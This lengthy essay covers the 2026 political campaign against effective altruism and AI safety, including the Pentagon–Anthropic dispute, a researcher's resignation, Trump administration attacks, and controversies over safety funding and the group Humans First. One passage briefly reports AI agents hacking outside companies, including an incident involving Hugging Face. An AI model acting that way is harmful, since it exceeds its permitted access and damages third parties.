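The effective altruism label let Hegseth attribute Anthropic's refusal to help with mass surveillance and autonomous weapons to the ideology of rich people in Silicon Valley who thought themselves better than soldiers. Without that motive, he would have had to publicly defend punishing a contractor for the refusal itself, which would have been awkward. The label also fit what Sacks and Krishnan had been saying since the previous year, so Republicans who had followed them would already have connected the movement with the left. Many voters, however, may not have known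 the term.

The label may also have made such a harsh penalty easier to justify. A customer that dislikes a supplier's terms normally goes elsewhere, and the Pentagon soon reached an agreement with OpenAI for classified work. Vox Media wrote that the agreement would seemingly let the government analyse bulk data on Americans without a warrant. To call Anthropic a security risk, the Pentagon needed some reason to think the company was disloyal as well as difficult, and Hegseth cited its supposed beliefs.

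Effective altruists on the forum disagreed about what to do. One said they had "never been more proud" to belong to the movement. Another warned that it had "a PR problem with basically half the American political spectrum" and that defiance was making this worse. Others replied that Anthropic had already tried to work with the administration, and had supplied the military through a partner close to the administration, but had suffered anyway.

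Sacks changed his explanation slightly after the dispute. On a podcast on 27 March, he allowed that Anthropic might have acted out of ideology rather than a wish to shut out competitors. He still called the result "a form of regulatory capture", according to MRC Free Speech America, which by then described him as the former White House AI czar. He said rules that require permission to release models or sell chips favour big companies. This argument is stronger than the one he made in October because it doesn't depend on Clark and Amodei lying about their fears.

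Anthropic had promised to challenge the designation in court, and the two sides were still in court on 17 April 2026, when Amodei met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026), both sides tried to keep the Pentagon case separate from the company's dealings with the rest of the government. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported that by 1 May the White House was moving slowly towards letting Anthropic back in because its most advanced models were too powerful to ignore.

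## September 2026: The Trump administration's public campaign against effective altruism

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on X that he had quit Anthropic. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Six days later President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, and that week the Defense Department attacked effective altruism by name. Pete Hegseth had used the term against Anthropic in February, during a contract dispute with the company. In September officials used it more broadly, against the idea that AI development should slow down.

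Coxon had worked at Anthropic for about four months and gave up his equity by leaving, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Two researchers still at the company, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with him. Marks wrote that human extinction "could happen in the next few years".

The heads of the big AI companies soon asked for a slowdown themselves. AI agents had recently hacked outside companies in several incidents, including one involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. Dario Amodei argued in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that every leading developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collects the responses. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman also agreed, and later explained that pacing did not mean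 stopping. Musk's support is hard to reconcile with the view that the episode was a Democratic project, because he had spent more than anyone else to elect Trump in 2024.

Members of Congress had started reacting before most of this. By 11 September, dozens had called for urgent action, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bill he wrote with the Republican Nathaniel Moran to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a bipartisan select committee.

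Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, showed no sign of hurrying, and the House had only four working days left before the midterm elections. Many Democrats therefore talked about what they would do in 2027 if they won. Joe Morelle of New York said Republicans "should be ashamed". Democrats were thus already using AI safety against Republicans during the election season, while Trump accused Democrats of stirring up the panic.

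### The "Hoax Buster"

Trump answered on Monday 14 September with a burst of posts on Truth Social. He wrote of "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" that pleased only China. Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump put fear of AI in the same category as the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also asked why chief executives would want rules that could cripple their own companies.

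On the same day, Trump called Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, during an on-stage interview at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump told an audience of thousands of executives, investors and founders. Trump's adviser David Sacks co-hosts the podcast that gives the summit its name.

None of Trump's posts that Basu quotes mentions effective altruism, which his officials brought into the campaign. Trump's own account involved only Democrats, China and himself, and relied on an analogy with earlier accusations that his supporters already disbelieved.

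### The Pentagon's slogan

The Defense Department's post, "Americanism, not effective altruism", continued with a promise that the United States would stay "AI DOMINANT!" It came from DoWCTO, an account named for the department's chief technology officer. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, holds that title, and the account also shared his Fox News appearance, so the slogan seems to have come from his part of the department. The White House then reposted it, as Johnston (2026) noted in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*

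On Fox, Michael blamed calls for AI safety on a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian", according to Scribner. Gold (2026) described the administration as casting effective altruists "as the enemy" in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*. Nolan and Forlini thought the purpose was to discredit public anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. They wrote that the administration worried that rules would help China catch up and that a slowdown would hurt a stock market that AI companies had lifted.

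Effective altruists were a convenient enemy. They lean left, and opponents can easily portray them as an out-of-touch elite because they are highly educated, about 69 percent male and 75 percent white, with an average age of 32. Some have argued for open borders, and critics circulated those arguments online.

The slogan reflects a real disagreement. Effective altruists generally value a foreigner's life as much as an American's, which is why so much of their money has gone to malaria nets abroad, and a nationalist can reject that principle. But this disagreement has little to do with AI risk. A catastrophe of the kind Coxon described would kill Americans too, so someone who cared only about Americans would have the same reason to prevent it.

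### Sacks and Vance tell the labs to stop

Sacks repeated his phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" and, with his podcast co-hosts, suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election and to competition from open-source AI. In a direct reply to Amodei and Altman, he wrote, "Go ahead and pace the frontier." He argued that if they found their unreleased models frightening, they should slow down without asking anyone's permission, and that demanding regulation first would look like "blackmail".

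Vice President JD Vance took a similar line, saying that developers who thought they were building Frankenstein shouldn't ask the government for rules because "number one, you should stop". His argument is hard to reconcile with Trump's claim that the danger was invented, since Vance allowed that the companies might be making something dangerous.

This argument doesn't depend on anyone's philosophy or donors, and it is a fair challenge to Amodei, who keeps building the models he warns about. The usual answer is that a company that stops alone loses customers and staff to rivals and leaves the world no safer, which is why Amodei appealed to every frontier company. Sacks told the developers to "agree not to build it", but an agreement among competitors to hold back a product could invite an antitrust case, so they might still need the government's help.

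### Was Coxon's resignation "orchestrated"?

By 16 September Sacks was suggesting that Coxon's resignation had been "orchestrated" (Hallas 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). The day before, Goertzel (2026), *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, had made the most detailed case for a similar claim. Ben Goertzel is an AI researcher and a longstanding critic of effective altruism's ideas about AI.

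Goertzel's main point was that Coxon had moved in effective altruist circles before he worked on large language models. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a "college of political technology" in London that has reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds. According to the Capital Research Center, a conservative watchdog, he received $20,159 in 2022 from a scholarship programme of Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Goertzel cited that figure but conceded that it was "online gossip at this point", because records naming individual recipients no longer seemed to be public. After resigning, Coxon told *Time* that he hoped to do work like that of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario.

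If the award is genuine, Coxon had a funding link to Anthropic's early investor and to the largest funder of AI safety. News stories that presented him as a programmer frightened by his own work left out something readers would have wanted to know. He was probably already worried when he joined OpenAI and Anthropic.

It is much weaker evidence that anyone planned Coxon's exit. Goertzel inferred planning from the timing and the general advice of 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation that encouraged people to take jobs at AI labs and change them from within. He also thought Coxon's fears were heartfelt. A scholarship of about $20,000 four years earlier does not explain why Coxon would give up Anthropic equity that, by Goertzel's account, was two months from vesting.

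### The memo about Dario Amodei

In the week of 21 September, a memo on effective altruism began circulating inside the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and report in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that a Trump political adviser who does not work for the White House drafted it with Trump in mind. The memo was a political document, not government policy.

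The memo's thesis was that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline". In its account, the movement prefers foreigners to citizens, "shrimp over families", hypothetical future people to the living, and possible machine minds to Americans. The memo also brought up abortion and veganism, but it did not tie them directly to Amodei or connect them to Sam Bankman-Fried, whom it also mentioned.

Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, both appeared among the people who "built the [EA] network". Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, used to run Open Philanthropy. The author called these relationships "The Anthropic knot".

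The marriage is real, but the rest of the family claim is exaggerated. Ord and MacAskill founded the movement, and of the three people in the "knot", only Karnofsky built a major institution for it. Amodei may have been an early sympathiser, as Émile Torres, a philosopher hostile to the movement, says, but that doesn't make him a founder. The line about foreigners also misrepresents equal concern for all people as a preference for foreigners. Effective altruists send money abroad because they think it saves more lives per dollar there.

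In 2023, critics in Politico's coverage cited the marriage because it might give a company influence over regulation, but the memo used it to make Amodei look alien to ordinary conservatives. A source close to the administration told Curi and Caputo that Amodei embodied a "globalist approach to innovation" opposed to Trump's agenda. According to a senior official, White House staff had advised months earlier against a meeting between Trump and Amodei because "Dario's a little too weird" for the president.

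Fear of world government gave the word "globalist" some of its force. A slowdown that included China would require an international agreement, and Trump quickly rejected that idea. Altman had also endorsed a slowdown, yet he was due to attend Trump's state dinner for Xi Jinping the week the memo was circulating. Trump's surrogates saw Amodei as the easier opponent because of his politics as well as his warnings.

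Anthropic's people had for some time rejected the effective altruist label in interviews, though not in the company's formal statements to the administration. "I don't identify with that terminology," Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the principles on which Anthropic trains Claude, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has insisted that he is not a member of the movement. In these answers, they said how they see themselves but did not address the company's ties to the movement.

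A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company also criticized effective altruism, telling Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous".

### Bankman-Fried as Anthropic's "godfather"

Conservative writers supplied the connection to the Democratic Party, and their strongest example was Bankman-Fried. The most direct attempt was Strom (2026), *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, published by the website HotAir on 18 September. Strom conceded that some of the public alarm was "certainly organic" but attributed much of it to manipulation by a small group of friends.

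Two days later, the Washington Examiner published Doescher (2026), *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough*, which tied the party to the AI companies without relying on FTX. The table compares the main claims in both articles with the record.

| Writer | Claim | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Strom | Much of Anthropic's "original funding" came from a round led by Bankman-Fried | Right about the size, wrong about the order. The $580 million round was in 2022, after a $124 million investment in 2021 in which Moskovitz took part |
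| Strom | Bankman-Fried was one of the largest Democratic donors | True of gifts in his own name. It omits his hidden gift to One Nation and Ryan Salame's Republican donations |
| Strom | AI safety groups all share "the same financial interests" | Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn invested in Anthropic. Strom offers nothing to show that the groups they fund own any of it |
| Strom | The people asking for AI rules are largely those who asked for crypto rules | Bankman-Fried did lobby on crypto. Musk and Altman, who backed the slowdown, were not part of his circle |
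| Doescher | The leaders of the AI labs asked Washington for regulation and a slowdown | True |
| Doescher | Democrats "marched in lockstep" behind those leaders | False. They disagreed among themselves, and many spoke up before the leaders did |

Strom's financial claim has a factual basis. Bankman-Fried's $500 million was roughly 70 percent of the money in those first two rounds, so Anthropic's early growth did depend on him. However, the company already had its founders and its concern with safety when he invested. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the last of the shares in 2024, and Bankman-Fried was in prison in 2026, so he is very unlikely to have been directing Anthropic's policy then.

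The "spiritual" half of the headline is based on both men's association with effective altruism. Strom also reproduced a post in which a group called Innovation Council accused Amodei of copying Bankman-Fried's tactics to win a "regulatory monopoly". Both men asked for regulation of their own industries, but so have many honest businesses, and the comparison can't show whether a given AI rule is good.

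Doescher's claim of "lockstep" is easier to test, and it fits poorly with the positions lawmakers took. Sanders and Casar wanted to ban superintelligence, which goes well beyond what Altman meant by pacing. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had not decided whether to support a select committee. A senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make "extreme predictions" usually damage their own credibility.

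Still, unlike the Pentagon's slogan, the two articles together let a reader who had never heard of effective altruism associate it with a convicted fraudster, his Democratic donations and the Democrats calling for regulation that September.

### Republicans who disagreed

Several Republicans ignored the hoax theory. Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida called for a special session of Congress on AI the day after Coxon's announcement. Moran wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudent policymaking to reduce the risks. Senator Susan Collins of Maine wanted to balance AI's promise with its dangers. Mike Rogers, a Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, said "we must slow down development of AI", a position close to Amodei's.

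Hashim and colleagues, whose publication favours regulation, pointed out that Republicans in close races were among those breaking with Trump. Close races may explain some of the dissent, but Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, was not running for office and had been urging his party to take AI more seriously.

A campaign backed by Trump's own supporters had already drawn suspicion over its links to effective altruism. In May, Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists signed a letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful new models before release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reported that effective altruists were involved in the origins of Humans First, the group behind the letter, and that some Trump allies wondered whether it was an "astroturf" outfit, meaning a front for big-money interests posing as a grassroots campaign.

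None of the Republican statements from September defends effective altruism. Luna, Moran, Collins and Rogers treated the danger of AI as a separate question, which is perhaps the simplest reply for a Republican.

### From an "AI Force" to a risk report

Trump then called for an "AI Force" to fight "doomers" (Curi, 2026). Curi reported on 21 September that officials and executives had spent the weekend jockeying to become his new AI czar.

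The body appeared in early October with a grander name and more conventional leadership. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would run the "Super Intelligence Force", and its members would include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Bessent was one of the two officials who had met Amodei when relations thawed in the spring.

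At its first meeting, the force commissioned a report on AI risk in cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control", and gave Emil Michael the job of setting up ways to report AI incidents (Hashim and Irwin 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). It did not launch a campaign against doomers. The report's subjects overlap heavily with the safety section of Biden's 2023 order, and model control is the worry most closely associated with effective altruists. Michael, who had called the ideology behind AI safety dystopian a month earlier, was now responsible for collecting some of the evidence that safety researchers had been asking for.

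Studying how to keep control of AI models would be pointless if the whole subject were a hoax, though commissioning a report commits the administration to very little, and a report can conclude that the risks are small.

Trump's own language hadn't softened by early October, when he called AI holdouts "THE ENEMY". One of the objections came from his right. Kyrylenko (2026) argued in *Trump Declares AI Holdouts "THE ENEMY" As Washington Targets Tech Critics*, an article in The New American, that technological ambitions do not override constitutional rights. The magazine had accused Open Philanthropy in 2023 of following an "authoritarian playbook" to justify government control of AI, and its distrust of government now extended to a Republican president who was promoting the technology.

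### Two accusations of a secret campaign

The case against effective altruists had changed little by late October. On October 29, The Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, ran Wang (2026), *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*. Wang alleged a "premeditated effort" by political action committees, philanthropies, research nonprofits and advocacy groups to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown.

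Many such organisations exist, and a few donors have paid for a large share of them. They very likely prepared for a time when the public would start listening. But preparing arguments and working with allies is ordinary advocacy, and Wang's stronger allegation requires evidence that effective altruists planned the September alarm. Groups that share funders and fears would have reacted to Coxon's posts in similar ways even if nobody had arranged it.

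Tyler Johnston made the reverse accusation on 25 September in Model Republic, a publication of the Midas Project, a watchdog critical of the AI industry. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts attacking AI safety advocates. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including the claims that effective altruism was a "doomer cult" and that AI safety belonged to the "woke left". All nine spiked immediately after Coxon resigned.

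Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House or the industry. They included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the All-In podcast and two industry political groups, Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. Johnston also found prolific critics with no known industry connection, and a few on the left who dismissed fears of AI as industry hype.

Johnston selected accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so his sample can't show what share of all criticism came from people with something to sell. A thread with 173 million views would also likely produce a sudden spike even if no one coordinated the response. Johnston conceded that well-funded groups were promoting the opposite message and deserved scepticism too.

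In November, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* provided better evidence of paid promotion. It identified more than 80 influencers on X who had "likely" been paid to share largely pro-industry articles, including attacks on "AI doomers", over more than a year. The influencer marketing company Urban Legend appeared to have organised the campaigns. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI, a dark-money group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Other campaigns shared connections with Innovation Council Action.

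Most of the posts did not disclose any payment. If Model Republic is right about the payments, David Skaggs's 2023 complaint about masked funding applies more strongly to the influencers than to the Horizon fellows, because Horizon named its fellows publicly.

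## How AI safety funders and advocates tried to limit the damage

Years before Trump's officials attacked effective altruism by name, people in AI safety worried about becoming a partisan target. They tried to stay out of elections, worked quietly with whoever held power, looked for donors other than Dustin Moskovitz and courted conservatives. These efforts did not prevent the attacks of 2026, and some of them gave the attackers material to use.

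### Staying out of elections

After Carrick Flynn lost his Oregon primary in 2022, one effective altruist advised the movement on its forum not to run candidates again. The author noted that only about 3 percent of effective altruists called themselves right-wing and nearly all lived in districts that only a Democrat could win, so any politicians the movement elected would become a faction of the Democratic Party. Republicans would then be harder to recruit and work with, and anyone running against an effective altruist would have a reason to attack the movement. The author thought the movement's main political advantage was that nobody had yet organised against it.

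The author also thought Flynn's supporters had overrated what one new congressman could do. They hoped he would rescue the White House's $65 billion pandemic plan. But forecasters gave Republicans an 87 percent chance of winning the House that year, and the most likely obstacle to the plan was a filibuster in the Senate, where Flynn would have had no vote. Only 14 of the 101 new representatives in the previous Congress had been the main sponsor of a bill that passed. The author argued that it was better to influence politicians already in office on subjects that neither party cared much about. Nobody on the forum had suggested the alternative of becoming congressional staff.

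Open Philanthropy was already paying people to do that. Its fellows followed the spirit of the advice, and the Horizon Institute insisted that it pursued no policy goals, but Politico still drew national attention to them in October 2023.

The advice also did not limit donations. It expressly exempted support for other people's campaigns, and Moskovitz later gave about $50 million in the 2024 election. Abstaining became harder still once AI investors started spending on elections. By 2026 safety donors were giving again, partly through Public First Action, which sends money to Democratic and Republican super PACs. Anthropic was its only publicly disclosed donor, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, although Anthropic barred the group from using its $20 million in federal elections.

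### Quiet work with whoever governs

In 2025, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, argued for working out of sight. He thought most concrete progress on the worst AI risks had come from "dozens of people toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years". His examples included the government AI safety institutes, limits on chip exports and the AI companies' own safety policies. Public argument might be necessary, he wrote, but it was a small part of the work.

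Experts can in principle do this work under any president, but it began to succeed while Joe Biden was in office. In a 2025 online discussion among AI safety advocates, one participant argued that their manner hadn't been partisan at all. They had taken technocratic proposals to the people in power, and "it sort of worked". But in the participant's view, the Biden administration's adoption of some of those proposals was enough on its own to create lasting Republican opposition to a subject that had been fairly neutral.

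An advocate from the Center for AI Policy, the lobbying group that ran short of money that year, disputed the word "lasting". The advocate reported that Republican staffers were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting to learn the Trump administration's position. In the advocate's view, the real mistake had been bypassing Congress with an executive order, since a bill could have had sponsors from both parties. The order had also done little for safety relative to the political damage it caused, because a company could report that its model seemed dangerous and then release it anyway.

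Another participant replied that few people expected Congress to act soon, so anyone who thought time was short had good reason to try the White House. Requiring a company to report bad test results also gives it a strong incentive to fix the problems they reveal.

Republicans seem to have objected more to Biden than to testing AI models, since Trump later kept the AI Safety Institute under another name. But quiet work is risky under any president because it looks like concealment when a reporter finds it, as happened to RAND. *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, an essay addressed to other advocates, describes a trap in which advocates' attempts to control other people backfire, and the failure makes them more worried, so they seek even more control. The essay suggests relying instead on the coalition to grow as AI becomes more capable and more people start to worry. That requires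 patience, which is difficult for people who expect a catastrophe within a few years.

### New donors and a new name

In 2024 Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, stopped funding several causes that made up less than 5 percent of its annual grants. Open Philanthropy admitted that relying so heavily on one funder was a "structural risk", especially for work on catastrophes.

In a forum discussion of the decision, Moskovitz, the movement's largest donor, wrote that he too had hoped there would be several large donors once FTX arrived. He was already worried about political revenge before Trump returned to office, and listed "anxiety about potential retribution from our national political work" among the non-financial burdens of his giving. He has since deleted his account, and *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* explains that his comments now appear as anonymous.

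By the end of that year, Open Philanthropy was advising more than 20 other philanthropists. Muehlhauser said some organisations might prefer donors with no ties to AI companies or to Open Philanthropy's other grantees. This was a sensible answer to the complaints of 2023, which were largely about such ties.

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its communications director explained the change in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). Many outsiders thought Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were the same organisation, which was less and less true. People also confused it with "other, better-known organizations". The post doesn't name them, but OpenAI and George Soros's Open Society Foundations are obvious guesses. "Open" had also referred partly to the radical transparency of the organisation's early years, when it published notes from nearly every conversation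 with an expert, but it gave up that transparency as it grew.

An agency came up with the new name. "Co" stands for collaboration and "efficient" for cost-effectiveness, and a coefficient in mathematics multiplies whatever it is paired with. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre on philanthropy, that the name marked the start of its work as an "explicitly multidonor" organisation.

None of these explanations mentions politics or effective altruism. When Vox asked the chief executive, Alexander Berger, what problem the name change would solve, he answered, "There's not a problem that it's trying to solve." The interview, republished by QOSHE as *One of the world's most influential philanthropies is changing its name* (2025), describes the organisation as "inescapably associated" with effective altruism.

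Open Philanthropy's leaders began debating a new name in February 2025 and showed it to staff in October, so the change could not have been prompted by David Sacks's attack on the "Doomer Industrial Complex" about a week before it. They may still have wanted to leave an old reputation behind, since Ted Cruz's letter and Politico's investigation both came before the debate. But the stated reasons are enough to explain the change. Coefficient Giving had already raised over $100 million from other donors in 2024, and it would have had trouble attracting new ones if it presented itself as somebody else's foundation.

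Changing Open Philanthropy's name to Coefficient Giving did nothing to prevent attacks. Critics wrote "Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy)" or mentioned Moskovitz alongside the new name. The new website may even have increased suspicion, because each fund now features its own selection of grants instead of listing them in one central database. Contributors to the funds are also named only if they agree.

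The search for new donors is complicated by the fact that the people most eager to fund AI safety are employees of AI companies. Coefficient Giving's showcase funds with many donors were for lead poisoning and economic growth. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Coefficient Giving's next $40 billion a year depends on two stock market listings. That figure calls for some caution, since it is about forty times what the organization gave in 2025. But even a small part of it would make the field less dependent on Moskovitz and more dependent on fortunes made from AI, which was the critics' original complaint.

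### Money for conservative groups

In late 2024, as Republicans prepared to take over the White House and Congress, Muehlhauser described his team's grants. Because the team was unsure how large the risks were or what would reduce them, it spent most of its AI money on training people and on basic research. It spent almost no time promoting policies itself and instead funded many groups that developed and argued for policies, sometimes opposing ones.

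He wrote that reducing catastrophic risk was neither a liberal nor a conservative goal, and that nearly all the American work he funded was nonpartisan or bipartisan. But most people in the field were left of centre and mainly knew others like themselves. He therefore called work that engaged conservatives "especially urgent and neglected", and his team regularly recommended such projects to several funders.

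When a reader noticed that Muehlhauser hadn't listed Good Ventures among those funders, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had told his team it wasn't the right funder for "some kinds" of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, though the boundaries were unclear and might change. He thought money wasn't the obstacle, because other donors had millions available, perhaps tens of millions, and his team had found only a few projects good enough to recommend.

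Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, had made the much stronger accusation, based on what he had heard, that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center", because Moskovitz was active in the Democratic Party and didn't want to be associated with it. Groups that depended on the money, in his account, would then avoid Republicans for fear of losing it. Habryka had a grievance because his own organisation had lost Good Ventures' support, but the incentive he described is plausible even if no one ever threatened these groups.

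They disagreed partly about how much the other donors mattered. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures provided about 95 percent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said that was wrong, particularly for AI policy, where Habryka admitted he could see less of the funding. If Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year, as Habryka estimated, and others gave the $100 million reported for 2024, its share was closer to 85 percent. Habryka would have discounted gifts that the others would have made anyway. On either figure, a conservative group that Good Ventures turned down had lost its best prospect for funding.

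Habryka overstated Good Ventures' reluctance to fund right-of-centre work, since its money helped pay for fellows in Republican offices, but his basic complaint was right. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would now consider "a wider range" of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case, so it had previously excluded some. When a forum user had earlier asked for examples of right-of-centre grants, someone cited a Norwegian think tank's work on foreign aid. The main donor's reluctance harmed a field that opponents were already calling Democratic.

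Opponents gave funders little credit for grants to conservative groups. The Daily Signal's *AI Claims Political Neutrality* counted $976,000 from Coefficient Giving as left-leaning money, although it went to a think tank that belongs to a conservative network. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine*, a 2026 report from an "America First" advocacy group, traced $5.9 billion of spending to a class of donors around Moskovitz. The group also claimed, according to the Washington Examiner, that the movement had hired half a dozen Republican-connected lobbyists and firms "to provide them cover". By that reasoning, a safety group could not disprove the charge of partisanship by hiring Republicans.

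The New York Post presented Bull Moose's $5.9 billion total as "doomers" spending a fortune. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called this deceptive. The total includes $3.9 billion in Coefficient Giving grants, which is roughly everything the organisation has ever given, including grants for malaria vaccines and farm animals.

### Humans First

The most ambitious attempt to reach conservatives was Humans First, which began as a project of the Center for AI Safety. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, 77 percent of Republicans wanted guardrails on AI, compared with 82 percent of Democrats. Humans First therefore reasoned that conservative voters already supported guardrails and needed someone they trusted to organise them.

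Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* gives the fullest account of the group. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder. Joe Allen, a former concert rigger, covered technology for Steve Bannon's "War Room" programme. He objected to AI largely on religious and cultural grounds and never believed it would kill everyone, but he thought the "doomers" had found a good basis for a social movement. In mid-2025 he began planning one with the Center's Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks. Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the group in California in January 2026.

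Humans First began with a left wing, led by Alexander McCoy, a former Marine who had helped organise events for Kamala Harris, and a right wing, led by Amy Kremer. Kremer had been a Tea Party organiser and had founded Women for Trump. She had also helped get the permit for the rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, though she did not join the attack. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI recommended her after the Center's staff asked him who could lead conservatives.

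The group held nine town halls in March, beginning in Florida, where it supported Governor Ron DeSantis's AI bill. At one in a Manhattan church, a Spitfire News reporter found a mostly liberal audience, three speakers from left-wing organising, and Allen sitting in a back corner. The organisers asked politicians to refuse money from 11 companies, including Anthropic, which makes it less likely that the group is a front for Anthropic's investors.

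Half an hour into the meeting, Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, called Humans First "a censorship power play" on X and shared an article by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel. The post got more than 21 million views, and Elon Musk called the article "troubling", according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

Schachtel's article in The Dossier, *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, argued that effective altruists needed an organisation that didn't look like theirs, because conservatives distrusted their donors and institutions. He was right that Zhang and Agarwal worked for the Center when they set up the group, and that its website didn't mention its founders. He also reported that almost everyone shown on its early Instagram account worked for organisations linked to effective altruism.

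Schachtel's claim that the purpose was censorship is much weaker. He quoted no proposal from Humans First to restrict what an AI system may say, and argued instead that "safety" has often been a cover for controlling speech. He also conceded that Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck, who had signed a related declaration on AI, might hold their views sincerely. He wrote that the organisers "didn't build these views" but "harvested them", though most political coalitions begin by recruiting people who already agree with them. Transformer later identified Schachtel as a policy adviser to the industry group Innovation Council Action.

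Allen told NBC News, "I have not been head-hunted and stooged." The Center, a large Open Philanthropy grantee, replied on X that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better". This was unlikely to persuade anyone who had looked up its grants. Jeremy Ornstein, one of the organisers, was more open. He said the Center had incubated the group and given it a loan, which the group would repay from donations.

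| Possible source of money | What the people involved disclosed |
|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | A start-up loan of undisclosed size, still unpaid when Transformer interviewed Kremer in the summer |
| Open Philanthropy, through the Center | More than $10.5 million to the Center between November 2022 and early 2024, by Transformer's count; more than $12 million by The Dossier's |
| Moskovitz directly | None, according to Kremer |
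| Other donors | Humans First did not answer Transformer's question |

Open Philanthropy's money helped build the organisation that created Humans First. It is not known whether any of that money went into the loan, and nobody has produced evidence that Moskovitz or his staff asked for the group to be created or knew about it beforehand. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that Moskovitz hadn't given to the Center for several years and that the group was independent by the time she joined. "I don't know who he is," she said. Her denial may well be true, but it doesn't address the loan, and publishing the amount would have been the easiest way to answer the charge.

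Some effective altruists were conservatives. One of them, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, was angry at Sacks's post and urged the movement to "fight back harder" against officials who smeared it. Another effective altruist replied that the best rebuttals would come from fair-minded people outside the movement.

In April, a month after the Manhattan meeting, Humans First became a purely conservative group with Kremer as its chair. She said the left and right spoke and worked too differently to share an organisation. In Transformer's view, the accusations also played a significant part. McCoy left, and so did Allen, who had wanted a nonpartisan group. The new staff included a former Trump campaign surrogate and a former White House adviser. The group's May letter to Trump attacked "unelected elites" for experimenting on the public, Axios reported.

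The change did not satisfy any of the objectors. In June, critics discovered that the group used a progressive fundraising platform. When it joined local protests against data centres in July, Berrien accused it in *Fake MAGA?* of relying on a leftist network. Some people did bring anti-Trump signs to the protests. The group's spokesman, Chris Barron, answered that Trump's movement had grown by converting people. A source told Axios in *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) that nobody in the group had "any access, visibility, or influence in the White House at all".

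At a protest in New Jersey, Transformer's reporter found more than 30 people marching. Few knew anything about Humans First, and a local organiser had learned only that day who Kremer was. The protesters were not astroturf, but they had come to stop a data centre, so their anger doesn't show that conservatives had adopted the Center's worries about catastrophe.

### Do partisan allies endanger the issue?

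Advocates still disagree about how much this matters. Some fear that AI safety will become like climate change, with voters divided by party and Congress unable to act. One of the best arguments for caution comes from Anton Leicht's *The Flood*, a summer 2026 essay about the money that AI company employees were about to have.

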